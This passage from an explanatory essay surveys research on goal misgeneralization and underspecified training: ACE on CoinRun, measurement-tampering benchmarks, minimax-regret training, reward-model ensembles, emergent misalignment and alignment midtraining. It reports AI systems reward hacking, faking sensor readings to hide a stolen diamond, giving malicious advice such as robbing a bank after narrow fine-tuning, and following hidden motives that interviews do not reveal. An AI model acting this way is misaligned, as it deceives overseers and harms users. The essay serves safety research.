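3. Use ACE to compare the new images with the records and produce two candidate rewards. One, R₀, corresponded to going right and the other, R₁, to getting the coin.
4. Show a person one image that scores highly under each candidate. The person picks the coin, which takes one bit of information.
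5. Train the agent for 100,000 more time steps on levels of the new kind, using R₁ as its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" agent that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. Their ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. Their baseline was a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps. They ran each agent on 50,000 new levels.

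| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Ordinary agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Sampling 50,000 levels gives each figure a standard error of only about 0.2 points, so the differences are real for these particular agents. The prudent agent's result is also encouraging, because it improved without being told which reward was right. Averaging works well here because the two goals rarely conflict.

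Armstrong and colleagues call the final result a more than four-fold improvement over the ordinary agent. That figure is the ratio of the two agents' gains over the baseline, 16.20 / 3.63 ≈ 4.5. It depends heavily on the baseline, because the ordinary agent beat it by only 3.63 points. With a baseline two points lower, the ratio would have been 18.20 / 5.63 ≈ 3.2. The share of levels in which the agent got the coin rose by a factor of 1.2, and the share in which it missed the coin fell from 40.87% to 28.30%, or by about 31%.

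The comparison lacks two useful controls. The first is an agent trained on randomly placed coins with the real reward. It would have shown how many of the remaining misses were avoidable, since some may be due to monsters and difficult jumps. The second is an agent with R₀ as its reward and the same amount of practice on the new kind of level as the ACE agent. It would have shown how much of the ACE agent's gain came from that practice, which the ordinary agent did not have. The practice probably does not explain the whole gain, since it amounted to only 0.05% of the ordinary agent's training. In one level, the ACE agent also turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent had left behind while jumping against the far wall.

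The paper's full title describes it as solving goal misgeneralization, and its conclusion suggests that ACE could scale to a full solution. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, attributed the claim of a breakthrough to the company. The evidence is the developers' own test on one game, which gives a single figure for each agent and no indication of how much results vary between training runs. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain how it derives the two rewards, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. No independent replication appears to have followed.

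The experiment shows that a system can turn one ambiguous reward into two recognisable candidate goals, at least when they are as visually distinct as a coin and the end of a level. The same method might not work when the goals are harder to picture or when there are more than two.

### Disagreeing only where it is plausible

Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues published a version of ACE for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). They list this version as "patent pending". Outsiders can now examine it, but its publication does not replicate the CoinRun result.

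Like DivDis, it trains two heads to fit the labelled data and to differ on unlabelled target inputs. It differs from DivDis in asking for disagreement on only a few of them. The developer supplies a lower bound on the mix rate, the smallest share of target inputs on which she expects the two hypotheses to conflict. At each training step, ACE scores every target input for the two ways in which the heads can disagree. For "head 1 answers camel and head 2 answers cow", the score is

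p₁(camel) × p₂(cow)

It selects the k highest-scoring inputs for each kind of disagreement and treats the conflicting answers as if they were correct labels:

loss = (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(camel) − log p₂(cow) ] + (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel) ]

The first sum runs over the inputs selected for the first kind of disagreement, and the second runs over those selected for the second kind. With 64 target photographs in a batch and a lower bound of 10%, k is 3, so ACE trains the heads to disagree on only about six photographs. In the experiments, the bound started at zero and rose gradually during training.

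The earlier methods, DivDis and D-BAT, both penalise the pair of heads the developer wants, one using the animal and the other the ground, when few of the target photographs are ambiguous. ACE gives this pair a loss of zero if the batch contains enough ambiguous photographs of each kind. Daniels and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the lower bounds do not exceed the true rates. They also point out that a loss can have this property and still be useless for finding the pair. One example is the ordinary training loss.

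Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six completely correlated datasets, including versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above and poorly below that. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how often the hypotheses conflict. The researchers suggest trying several bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out data, but they knew the right answers when they set the threshold for "noticeably".

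The bound mattered on the original Waterbirds data too, where some training images break the pattern.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 51.1% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 53.9% |
| DivDis | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 70.9% |

DivDis's figure has an uncertainty of about 8 points, so its gap to the better version of ACE could be noise.

ACE also amplifies whatever disagreement the heads already have. If both initially rely on the same easy feature, small accidental differences may determine which inputs ACE selects. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the labelled data.

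### The diamond or the sensors

Sometimes the proxy is the measurement itself. A system that guards a diamond might be rewarded when sensors report that the diamond is there. The goals "keep the diamond safe" and "keep the sensors reporting a diamond" agree as long as nobody interferes with the sensors.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned this problem into four text datasets.

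| Dataset | Measurements | Fact they are meant to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | The vault's greatest shine and hardness, and its printed description | Whether the diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Whether an AI in the story earned its target profit |
| Text properties | Whether an edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the original text met the condition for those edits |
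| Function correctness | Results of several test cases | Whether a program is correct |

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the fact, and a larger untrusted part, where they sometimes do not. When every measurement is favourable, the case is a real positive if the fact is true and a fake positive if it is false. The vault is a short computer program. In one example, a robber's code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has already altered the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

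In the trusted examples, the measurements are completely correlated with the state of the diamond, so only fake positives can separate a predictor that tracks the diamond from one that tracks the measurements. Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones. The developer cannot label untrusted cases, because these cases represent situations that people do not understand well enough to judge.

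One of the best detectors in the original tests learned from failed tampering. It learned to recognise cases where the measurements contradict one another, as they might if a robber fools two sensors but not the third, and then looked for similar signs where all the measurements agree. If tampering always succeeds, the detector has no such cases to learn from. On function correctness, no technique closed much of the gap between simple baselines and a detector trained on the true answers.

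Daniels and colleagues tried ACE and DivDis on the vault and the stories, using small language models with 350 million and about one billion parameters. They labelled only the trusted cases and treated the rest as unlabelled. Over eight random seeds, the detector for failed tampering scored highest, at 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within about 0.01 of it on the vault. On the stories, ACE scored below the detector but well above the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

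These results are promising because ACE and DivDis ignored the untrusted measurements, so they might still work if an AI system never left traces of a failed attempt. However, ACE was helped by its lower bound of 10%, which was close to the actual share of fake positives among the untrusted cases. Daniels and colleagues also knew which way the heads should disagree. The measurements are almost always favourable when the diamond is safe, so the only important conflict is when they are favourable but the diamond is gone.

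The same asymmetry means that no person has to choose a head, because the head that outputs "no" on disputed cases must be the one that tracks the diamond. HappyFaces lacks this asymmetry, since a smiling face can carry the word "SAD" and an unsmiling face can carry the word "HAPPY". The results also come only from artificial cases. In the stories, for example, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome.

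### Searching for levels where the goals come apart

A designer who can generate new training situations and reward the agent correctly in them can also look for situations where the proxy fails and train the agent there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach using mazes in which a mouse has to reach some cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

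Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the current policy gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π (pi) is the current policy, θ is a level, V is the expected return under the intended reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. The method trains the policy against an adversary, a second algorithm that selects levels with high regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner.

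Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may end with this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the training tolerance ε, some policy within that tolerance pursues the proxy in deployment.

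Minimax-regret training instead minimises regret on the worst mix of levels the adversary can find. The policy can observe which level it is in, so an ideal policy would have no regret on any level. A policy within ε of that ideal has average regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment, so it cannot be losing much of the intended reward by pursuing a proxy.

The guarantee assumes an ideal adversary. In practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing algorithms. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels. The researchers compared both with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels. They varied the share of levels that separated the goals, using values from 0.001% to 10%.

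When the proxy was the corner, ordinary training misgeneralized until about 10% of the levels separated the intended goal from the proxy, whereas all the regret-based versions succeeded at 1%. Ordinary training needed only about 1% when the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay. The algorithm that edits levels succeeded in every environment at every share of separating levels above zero, but only when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level.

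Without that help, the algorithm did worse than ordinary training in the most complex environment, where the mouse collects keys and earns rewards for opening chests. The training levels mostly had many chests and few keys, and the proxy was to collect keys. The algorithm estimated the best possible return from the highest score so far in that level. In levels with few chests, the mouse rarely got a high score by chance, so the algorithm underestimated regret and gave too little weight to the levels that would have corrected the mouse's pursuit of the proxy.

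An adversary that can only repeat existing levels also cannot help if none of them separates the goals. In a further experiment, the editing algorithm overcame this problem when its edits could create levels that did. This solution requires that the designer can simulate the relevant situations.

Minimax-regret training also needs a correct reward in exactly those situations, an assumption that Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. ACE did not need one in CoinRun, where it used unrewarded images to find the two candidates and a person then chose between them. Minimax-regret training does not need this choice because the reward in each selected level already favours the intended goal.

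A wrong reward could therefore make the method harmful. Suppose the reward for guarding the diamond depends only on the sensors. A policy that lets a robber take the diamond and fakes the readings gets the full reward, so it has no regret. But an honest policy that loses the diamond has high regret, because faking the readings would have earned it the full reward. The adversary would select more levels like that one, and training would push the policy towards tampering.

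## Does this work for language models and the reward models that train them?

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to give answers that score highly. If the comparisons are ambiguous, the ambiguity can pass through the reward model into the language model's behaviour.

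### One pair of answers, many rewards

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. One answer correctly explains, in four sentences, that air scatters blue light more than red. The other wrongly says, in one sentence, that the sky reflects the sea. A rater prefers the first answer, but her choice doesn't show whether she valued its accuracy or its length.

Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

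P(first answer preferred) = σ(r(first) − r(second)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Let the score be r = a × accuracy + b × length, and suppose the better answer is always one unit higher on both. Its score is then higher by a + b. If raters choose the better answer 88% of the time, the data determine that a + b = 2, but not the individual values of a and b. The table shows what three of the possible rewards imply for a new pair in which the accurate answer is shorter.

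| Weight on accuracy, a | Weight on length, b | Accurate answer preferred, training pairs | Accurate answer preferred, new pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

Real preference data contain some short accurate answers, so they provide some information about a and b separately. But raters disagree and make mistakes, and a good reward model may predict only about 70% of their choices. Two reward models that are each wrong about 30% of familiar comparisons can differ on up to 60% of them.

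Training the language model then makes the ambiguity more harmful. It favours answers that score highly, even when the high score is a mistake, which is called reward hacking. The answers also become increasingly unlike the ones people compared, so the reward model has to score off-distribution inputs.

### Equal accuracy, different favourites

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the retraining protocol to reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models at each size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

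Reward models of the same size had similar held-out accuracy. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for the Reddit summaries, 69.2% for helpfulness and 91.3% for factual consistency, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Eisenstein and colleagues first used the reward models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. On summaries and helpfulness, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models' scores had much in common, but changing the seed still often changed which answer a user would see.

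A reward model will usually score its favourite answer higher than other models do, because it chose that answer partly by overestimating its score. Comparing the other models with each other is more informative. Those that shared the selecting model's pretraining gave its favourites much higher scores than models with different pretraining did, and this gap was still present at the largest model size. Fine-tuning the same pretrained copy again therefore tends to repeat the first reward model's errors, probably because the new one starts from the same learned features.

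The pretraining seed determined both the starting weights and the sample of web text each copy was trained on. No copy was trained on the whole collection, so the five copies had learned from different text. This may account for part of the extra variation.

The researchers also used the reward models in reinforcement learning, with the objective

average reward − λ × (distance from the original language model)

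The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's. As training went on, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the language model's summaries. Agreement fell most when λ was small, which let the language model move further from the old model, and when the reward models had different pretraining.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

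One remedy is to combine several reward models, so that an answer has to score well with more than one of them. As with the worst-case rule for combining rewards, the models' scores first need a common zero, because preferences determine only the difference between two answers' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues set this zero by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores, which pulls each pair towards opposite values such as 1 and −1.

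One study compared ensembles of five reward models that shared the same pretraining with ensembles of five whose pretraining differed. In the best-of-n test, each ensemble chose the highest-scoring of n summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward used to select the summary | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
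| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A second judge that had not seen these data also favoured ensembles whose members had different pretraining on summaries, but its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on helpfulness.

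Some errors survived even with different pretraining. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and lists were equally common among the preferred and the rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post, as the longest sequence of characters found in the same order in both, with gaps allowed, also doubled. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, since a summary that claims less has fewer chances to be wrong.

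In the sky example, this would happen if all five reward models had a positive b. Their average would also reward length, and their agreement would make the score look reliable. Simplicity bias could give every model a positive b, whatever its seed. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Cheaper ensembles and uncertain rewards

Later researchers have mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need or trained reward models to represent disagreement among people. One reward model built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma network takes up 9.34 gigabytes, so ten separate ones need over 90. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) instead put ten heads on one shared network, which kept the total at about 9.34 gigabytes and left only 20,480 trainable parameters, or 2,048 per head. The ten heads still gave different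 rewards, which the paper attributes to limited data and randomness in training. But the heads shared all their pretrained features, and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, sharing these features made reward models overrate the responses that the others scored highest.

LoRA is a middle option that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network, so each reward model can change how the network processes text without storing a full copy. According to the review of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of LoRA models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

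*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained reward models to differ from one another. Its eight models, each built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, together learn to reproduce the split in annotators' votes. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, a single model that always picks A has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. If six of eight equally weighted models pick A, the error is (0.75 − 0.7)² = 0.0025. To check that the models were distinct, the study compared how each one ranked 100 new answers to each of 50 questions, and the rankings clearly differed.

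*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a single model to give each answer a mean score and a standard deviation, using data on how often annotators disagreed.

Both methods could help an assistant serve people with different tastes, but the uncertainty in the sky example is different. Every annotator there might prefer the long, accurate answer. Unanimous votes would not train the eight models to differ or the single model to be uncertain, even though they leave a and b undetermined.

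### Insecure code and bad advice

Language models can also learn directly from example answers, which may fit both a narrow lesson and a broad one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. These examples fit both the narrow lesson "write insecure code" and the broad lesson "act maliciously". The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment.

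Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. They asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. All the sets of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

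The size of the effect depends on the model, the data and the questions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated Betley and colleagues' recipe on an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%), compared with the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues had reported. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time when each answered 168 questions eight times. Even these models' answers did not count as misaligned about two thirds of the time or more, so "act maliciously" is too simple a description of what they learned.

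### Why does the lesson spread?

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a character the model had already learned to represent. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. If the model already has such a feature from pretraining, strengthening it may be an easier way to fit the bad advice than learning a separate rule for each subject.

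When Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers, misalignment again spread to other subjects. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify".

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the average training question in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed almost no correlation before fine-tuning (−0.07), and models prompted to play an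 evil character did not show it either.

The figures come from the best-performing layer of each network, although many layers showed the pattern. For the advice datasets, closer questions were also more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to be harmful. Open-endedness cannot explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to distance in this way.

Li, Dai and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting medical advice as Python functions that return the advice. This cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity of 0.77), but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Models may therefore learn different broad lessons depending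 on which bad examples they are trained on.

These findings make it doubtful that one "persona" explains every case, but they do not rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation for GPT-4o, which Li, Dai and colleagues did not test.

### Can training keep the lesson narrow?

A model that learned the narrow solution would give bad financial advice but behave normally elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability.

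Zhang and colleagues looked for an alternative solution by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training step. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of its current solution. They wanted a run that fit the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The apparent differences between runs shrank as they asked more questions, and they found no meaningful alternative. The runs weren't rewarded for differing from one another, so this method is closer to changing the seed than to diverse-hypothesis training.

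Adding ordinary conversations to the training data seems to work better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of harmful advice, with chat data mixed in. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned on ten unrelated questions, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). The paper attributes this to the chat data. The method resembles adding photographs of cows on sand to the training data, since the conversations show how the model should behave outside the narrow subject. A developer can do this only for the kinds of situations she thinks of.

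Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour after training on insecure code. But such a fast recovery can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments in which a small number of good examples also appeared to reverse misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, further training could make the models misaligned again. Length was a spurious feature in these experiments, as it can be in a reward model.

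### The same examples, different values

What a model learns from ambiguous examples also depends on its earlier training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in its pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining progressed. In an artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining mix. The mix affected how far misalignment spread from a hard task but had little effect for an easy one.

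Other researchers have used earlier training to choose which lesson a model learns from underspecified data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on different sets of synthetic documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

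The first model came to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The experiment used four training seeds. Training on the documents without the cheese chats had a weaker effect.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and a task with clearer answers. A model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had little recent work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) of documents about one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments for which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on assignments for which the motives conflicted.

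| Motive in the documents | Choices that follow it after ambiguous examples only | With 2% of examples favouring the other motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | 92% | 46% |

The middle column is a clear case of underspecification in large language models, because identical examples led to nearly opposite choices. The result also suggests a way to build rival hypotheses on purpose. A developer could write down two explanations of her data, train a copy of the model on each, and then train both copies on the data. Unlike DivDis, this method requires her to think of the explanations first.

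Baines and colleagues present the last column as a weakness, because 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens. For disambiguation, this is partly good news, because a few examples in which the motives conflict can largely settle the choice between them, though mistaken examples can do so just as easily.

The contrary examples hardly changed how the charter-trained model talked. In conversation, the version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the version that followed it 13% of the time knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about equally, so the developer could not have found out which version she had by interviewing it.

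Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and results can vary a lot between random seeds. The effect also depends on the kind of training that follows. In a smaller model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after later training on example answers, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after training for reasoning and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

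### Ten samples, one interpretation

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, used programming tasks to test whether repeated sampling reveals what a request left open.

One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a program that returns the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's author wanted the largest whole number. To study such mismatches, Richter and Papadakis used deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of 378 tasks from the MBPP benchmark. They sampled programs from three models and treated two programs as the same interpretation if their outputs matched on every test input. The table shows the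 share of tasks for which all the samples agreed.

| Model | Type of task | 10 samples | 25 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ambiguous | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| | Incomplete | 66.1% | 59.5% |
| | Contradictory | 64.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Ambiguous | 50.3% | 43.9% |
| | Incomplete | 56.1% | 48.4% |
| | Contradictory | 57.1% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ambiguous | 73.0% | 23.8% |
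| | Incomplete | 50.3% | 43.4% |
| | Contradictory | 57.4% | 50.0% |

For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, the ten sampled programs behaved indistinguishably. Agreement is harmless if the samples share the intended interpretation, but they agreed on a wrong program for 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the original MBPP tasks. The altered tasks are artificial, so the rates for ordinary requests could differ.

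Ten samples are also too few to show that other interpretations are unlikely. If all ten agree, a developer can be 95% confident only that the other interpretations have a combined probability below about 26%. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need about 300 samples, the same as the number of training runs in the earlier calculation. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of this for the 378 tasks at over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten samples. Drawing 300 samples is still far cheaper than training 300 models.

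Disagreement between samples is still a useful warning, since the altered tasks produced more of it on average. Some coding tools ask the user a question whenever samples differ. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous tasks, this raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, well short of the 75.8% on the original tasks. But the tool asks nothing when all the samples share the same mistake, and when several wrong programs differ only in a detail, it asks only about that detail.

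Even unlimited samples from one model would show only how that model spreads its probability over answers. Training a rival model could produce one that fits the same training data but gives high probability to an answer the first model almost never produces. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, sampling the charter-trained model more often would measure its 90% and 10% more precisely, but it would not produce the model that chooses the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

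A rival model also applies its interpretation across many inputs, so the developer can compare two trained models task by task and see what each would do if she chose it. But if a single model returns the largest whole number in 30% of samples on each of two similar tasks, pairing one sample from each task doesn't show whether the 30% reflects a consistent rule.

### Has anyone trained a language model's values this way?

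There appears to be no published experiment that applies DivDis-style training to a large language model's values, although the field moves fast and one could easily have gone unnoticed. Daniels and colleagues came close in their diamond vault and story tests, which used small language models. But the heads in those tests had to separate a fact from measurements of it, rather than two accounts of what the model should value.

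It would be easier to start with reward models. Each input is a pair of answers and each output is a choice between them, so DivDis's mutual information penalty applies directly. If the developer presents every pair in both orders, each head chooses the first answer half the time, so no head can avoid the penalty by always giving the same response. The mutual information is then zero when two heads disagree on half of the pairs, as with the animal and ground heads. In the sky example, the accuracy and length heads would do this if the accurate answer were shorter in half of the unlabelled pairs. A head could still avoid the penalty by giving both answers in every unfamiliar pair the same score.

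Once a language model trains on one of the heads, it produces new kinds of answer on which the heads were never compared. The developer would need to collect unlabelled pairs of these answers and train the heads again, perhaps several times.

Many laboratories can afford to fine-tune a few versions of one model with LoRA, which Baines and colleagues used for the final stage of training even on their largest model. But these versions all share the same pretraining, so a feature the model did not learn then may be hard for any of them to use. Pretraining several large models to avoid this would cost far more.

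Open-ended answers are a more serious difficulty. Computing mutual information requires the probability of each pair of answers, which is easy to estimate when the only answers are "cow" and "camel". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, too many to estimate a probability for every pair. Comparing the models one token at a time avoids this problem, but the models could then satisfy the penalty by choosing different synonyms while giving the same advice.

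The developer could instead restrict the comparison to choices with a few options, like the crews, or measure how much more probable each model makes one fixed answer than another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* took the second approach, measuring how fine-tuning changed a model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. On a small validation set, this preference rose for nine out of ten pairs in each of three models. Comparing fixed answers avoids sampling, but it can detect only differences that the chosen pairs express.

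A language model judge could also sort free-form answers by the values they express, but the rival models could then exploit any errors it made. In Li, Dai and colleagues' study, the judge's harmfulness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human scores, and harmfulness is probably easier to recognise than the difference between two plausible values.

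## Could these methods reveal how a learned value will extend to kinds of situation nobody foresaw?

A cow on sand and a short accurate answer are new combinations of familiar things, and a developer can describe both before training. A learned value may also have to apply after the world has changed so much that the terms people used to teach it no longer fit. The people who gave the original judgements could not have labelled such cases.

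### When the old terms stop fitting

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects of its ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the goal may have no clear meaning there, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it has to translate its goal before it can pursue it.

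De Blanc proposed translating the goal through a map φ from the new ontology to the old one. If U gives a utility to every old state, then U(φ(state)) gives one to every new state. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four locations, then discovers it has five. His program searched for maps in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour, and the agent's observations, as accurately as possible. The best of ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

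Other goals translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would give the middle location a utility of about 0.5, and it is unclear whether anyone who set that goal would agree. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is too slow for large ontologies.

Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers similar cases in which the world changes rather than the agent's theory of it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the definition of death. Before the 20th century, people defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart always went with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Heart surgery broke that correlation, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors now generally use brain death,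 which may also need replacing if anyone learns to repair brains. Franklin and colleagues argue that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, so any of them can splinter. When the concept is part of a value, they call this value splintering.

### A confident verdict instead of an error

A utility function written as a table would reveal the problem, because it would have no entry for the fifth location. A neural network, by contrast, returns a score for every input of the right format, because it multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives. A classifier then turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so it cannot indicate that none of its categories apply unless the developer has added that option and trained the model to use it.

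Suppose a network judges whether a patient is dead from two signs, each +1 if it points to death and −1 if it points to life:

P(dead) = σ(a × heart + b × brain)

In the training data the two signs always agree, so the labels fix only the sum of the weights, as with accuracy and length in the sky example. If that sum is 4, every such network gives a dead patient a 98% chance of being dead. Suppose a surgeon then stops a patient's heart while the brain stays alive. A network with all its weight on the heart (a = 4, b = 0) gives a 98% chance of death, while one with all its weight on the brain (a = 0, b = 4) gives 2%. Only networks that split the weight fairly evenly give a very uncertain answer, and simplicity bias tends to put the weight on whichever sign is easier to read. The confidence comes from how strongly the sign predicted the label in training, so it doesn't indicate whether the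 concept still applies.

### Ana and her nine copies

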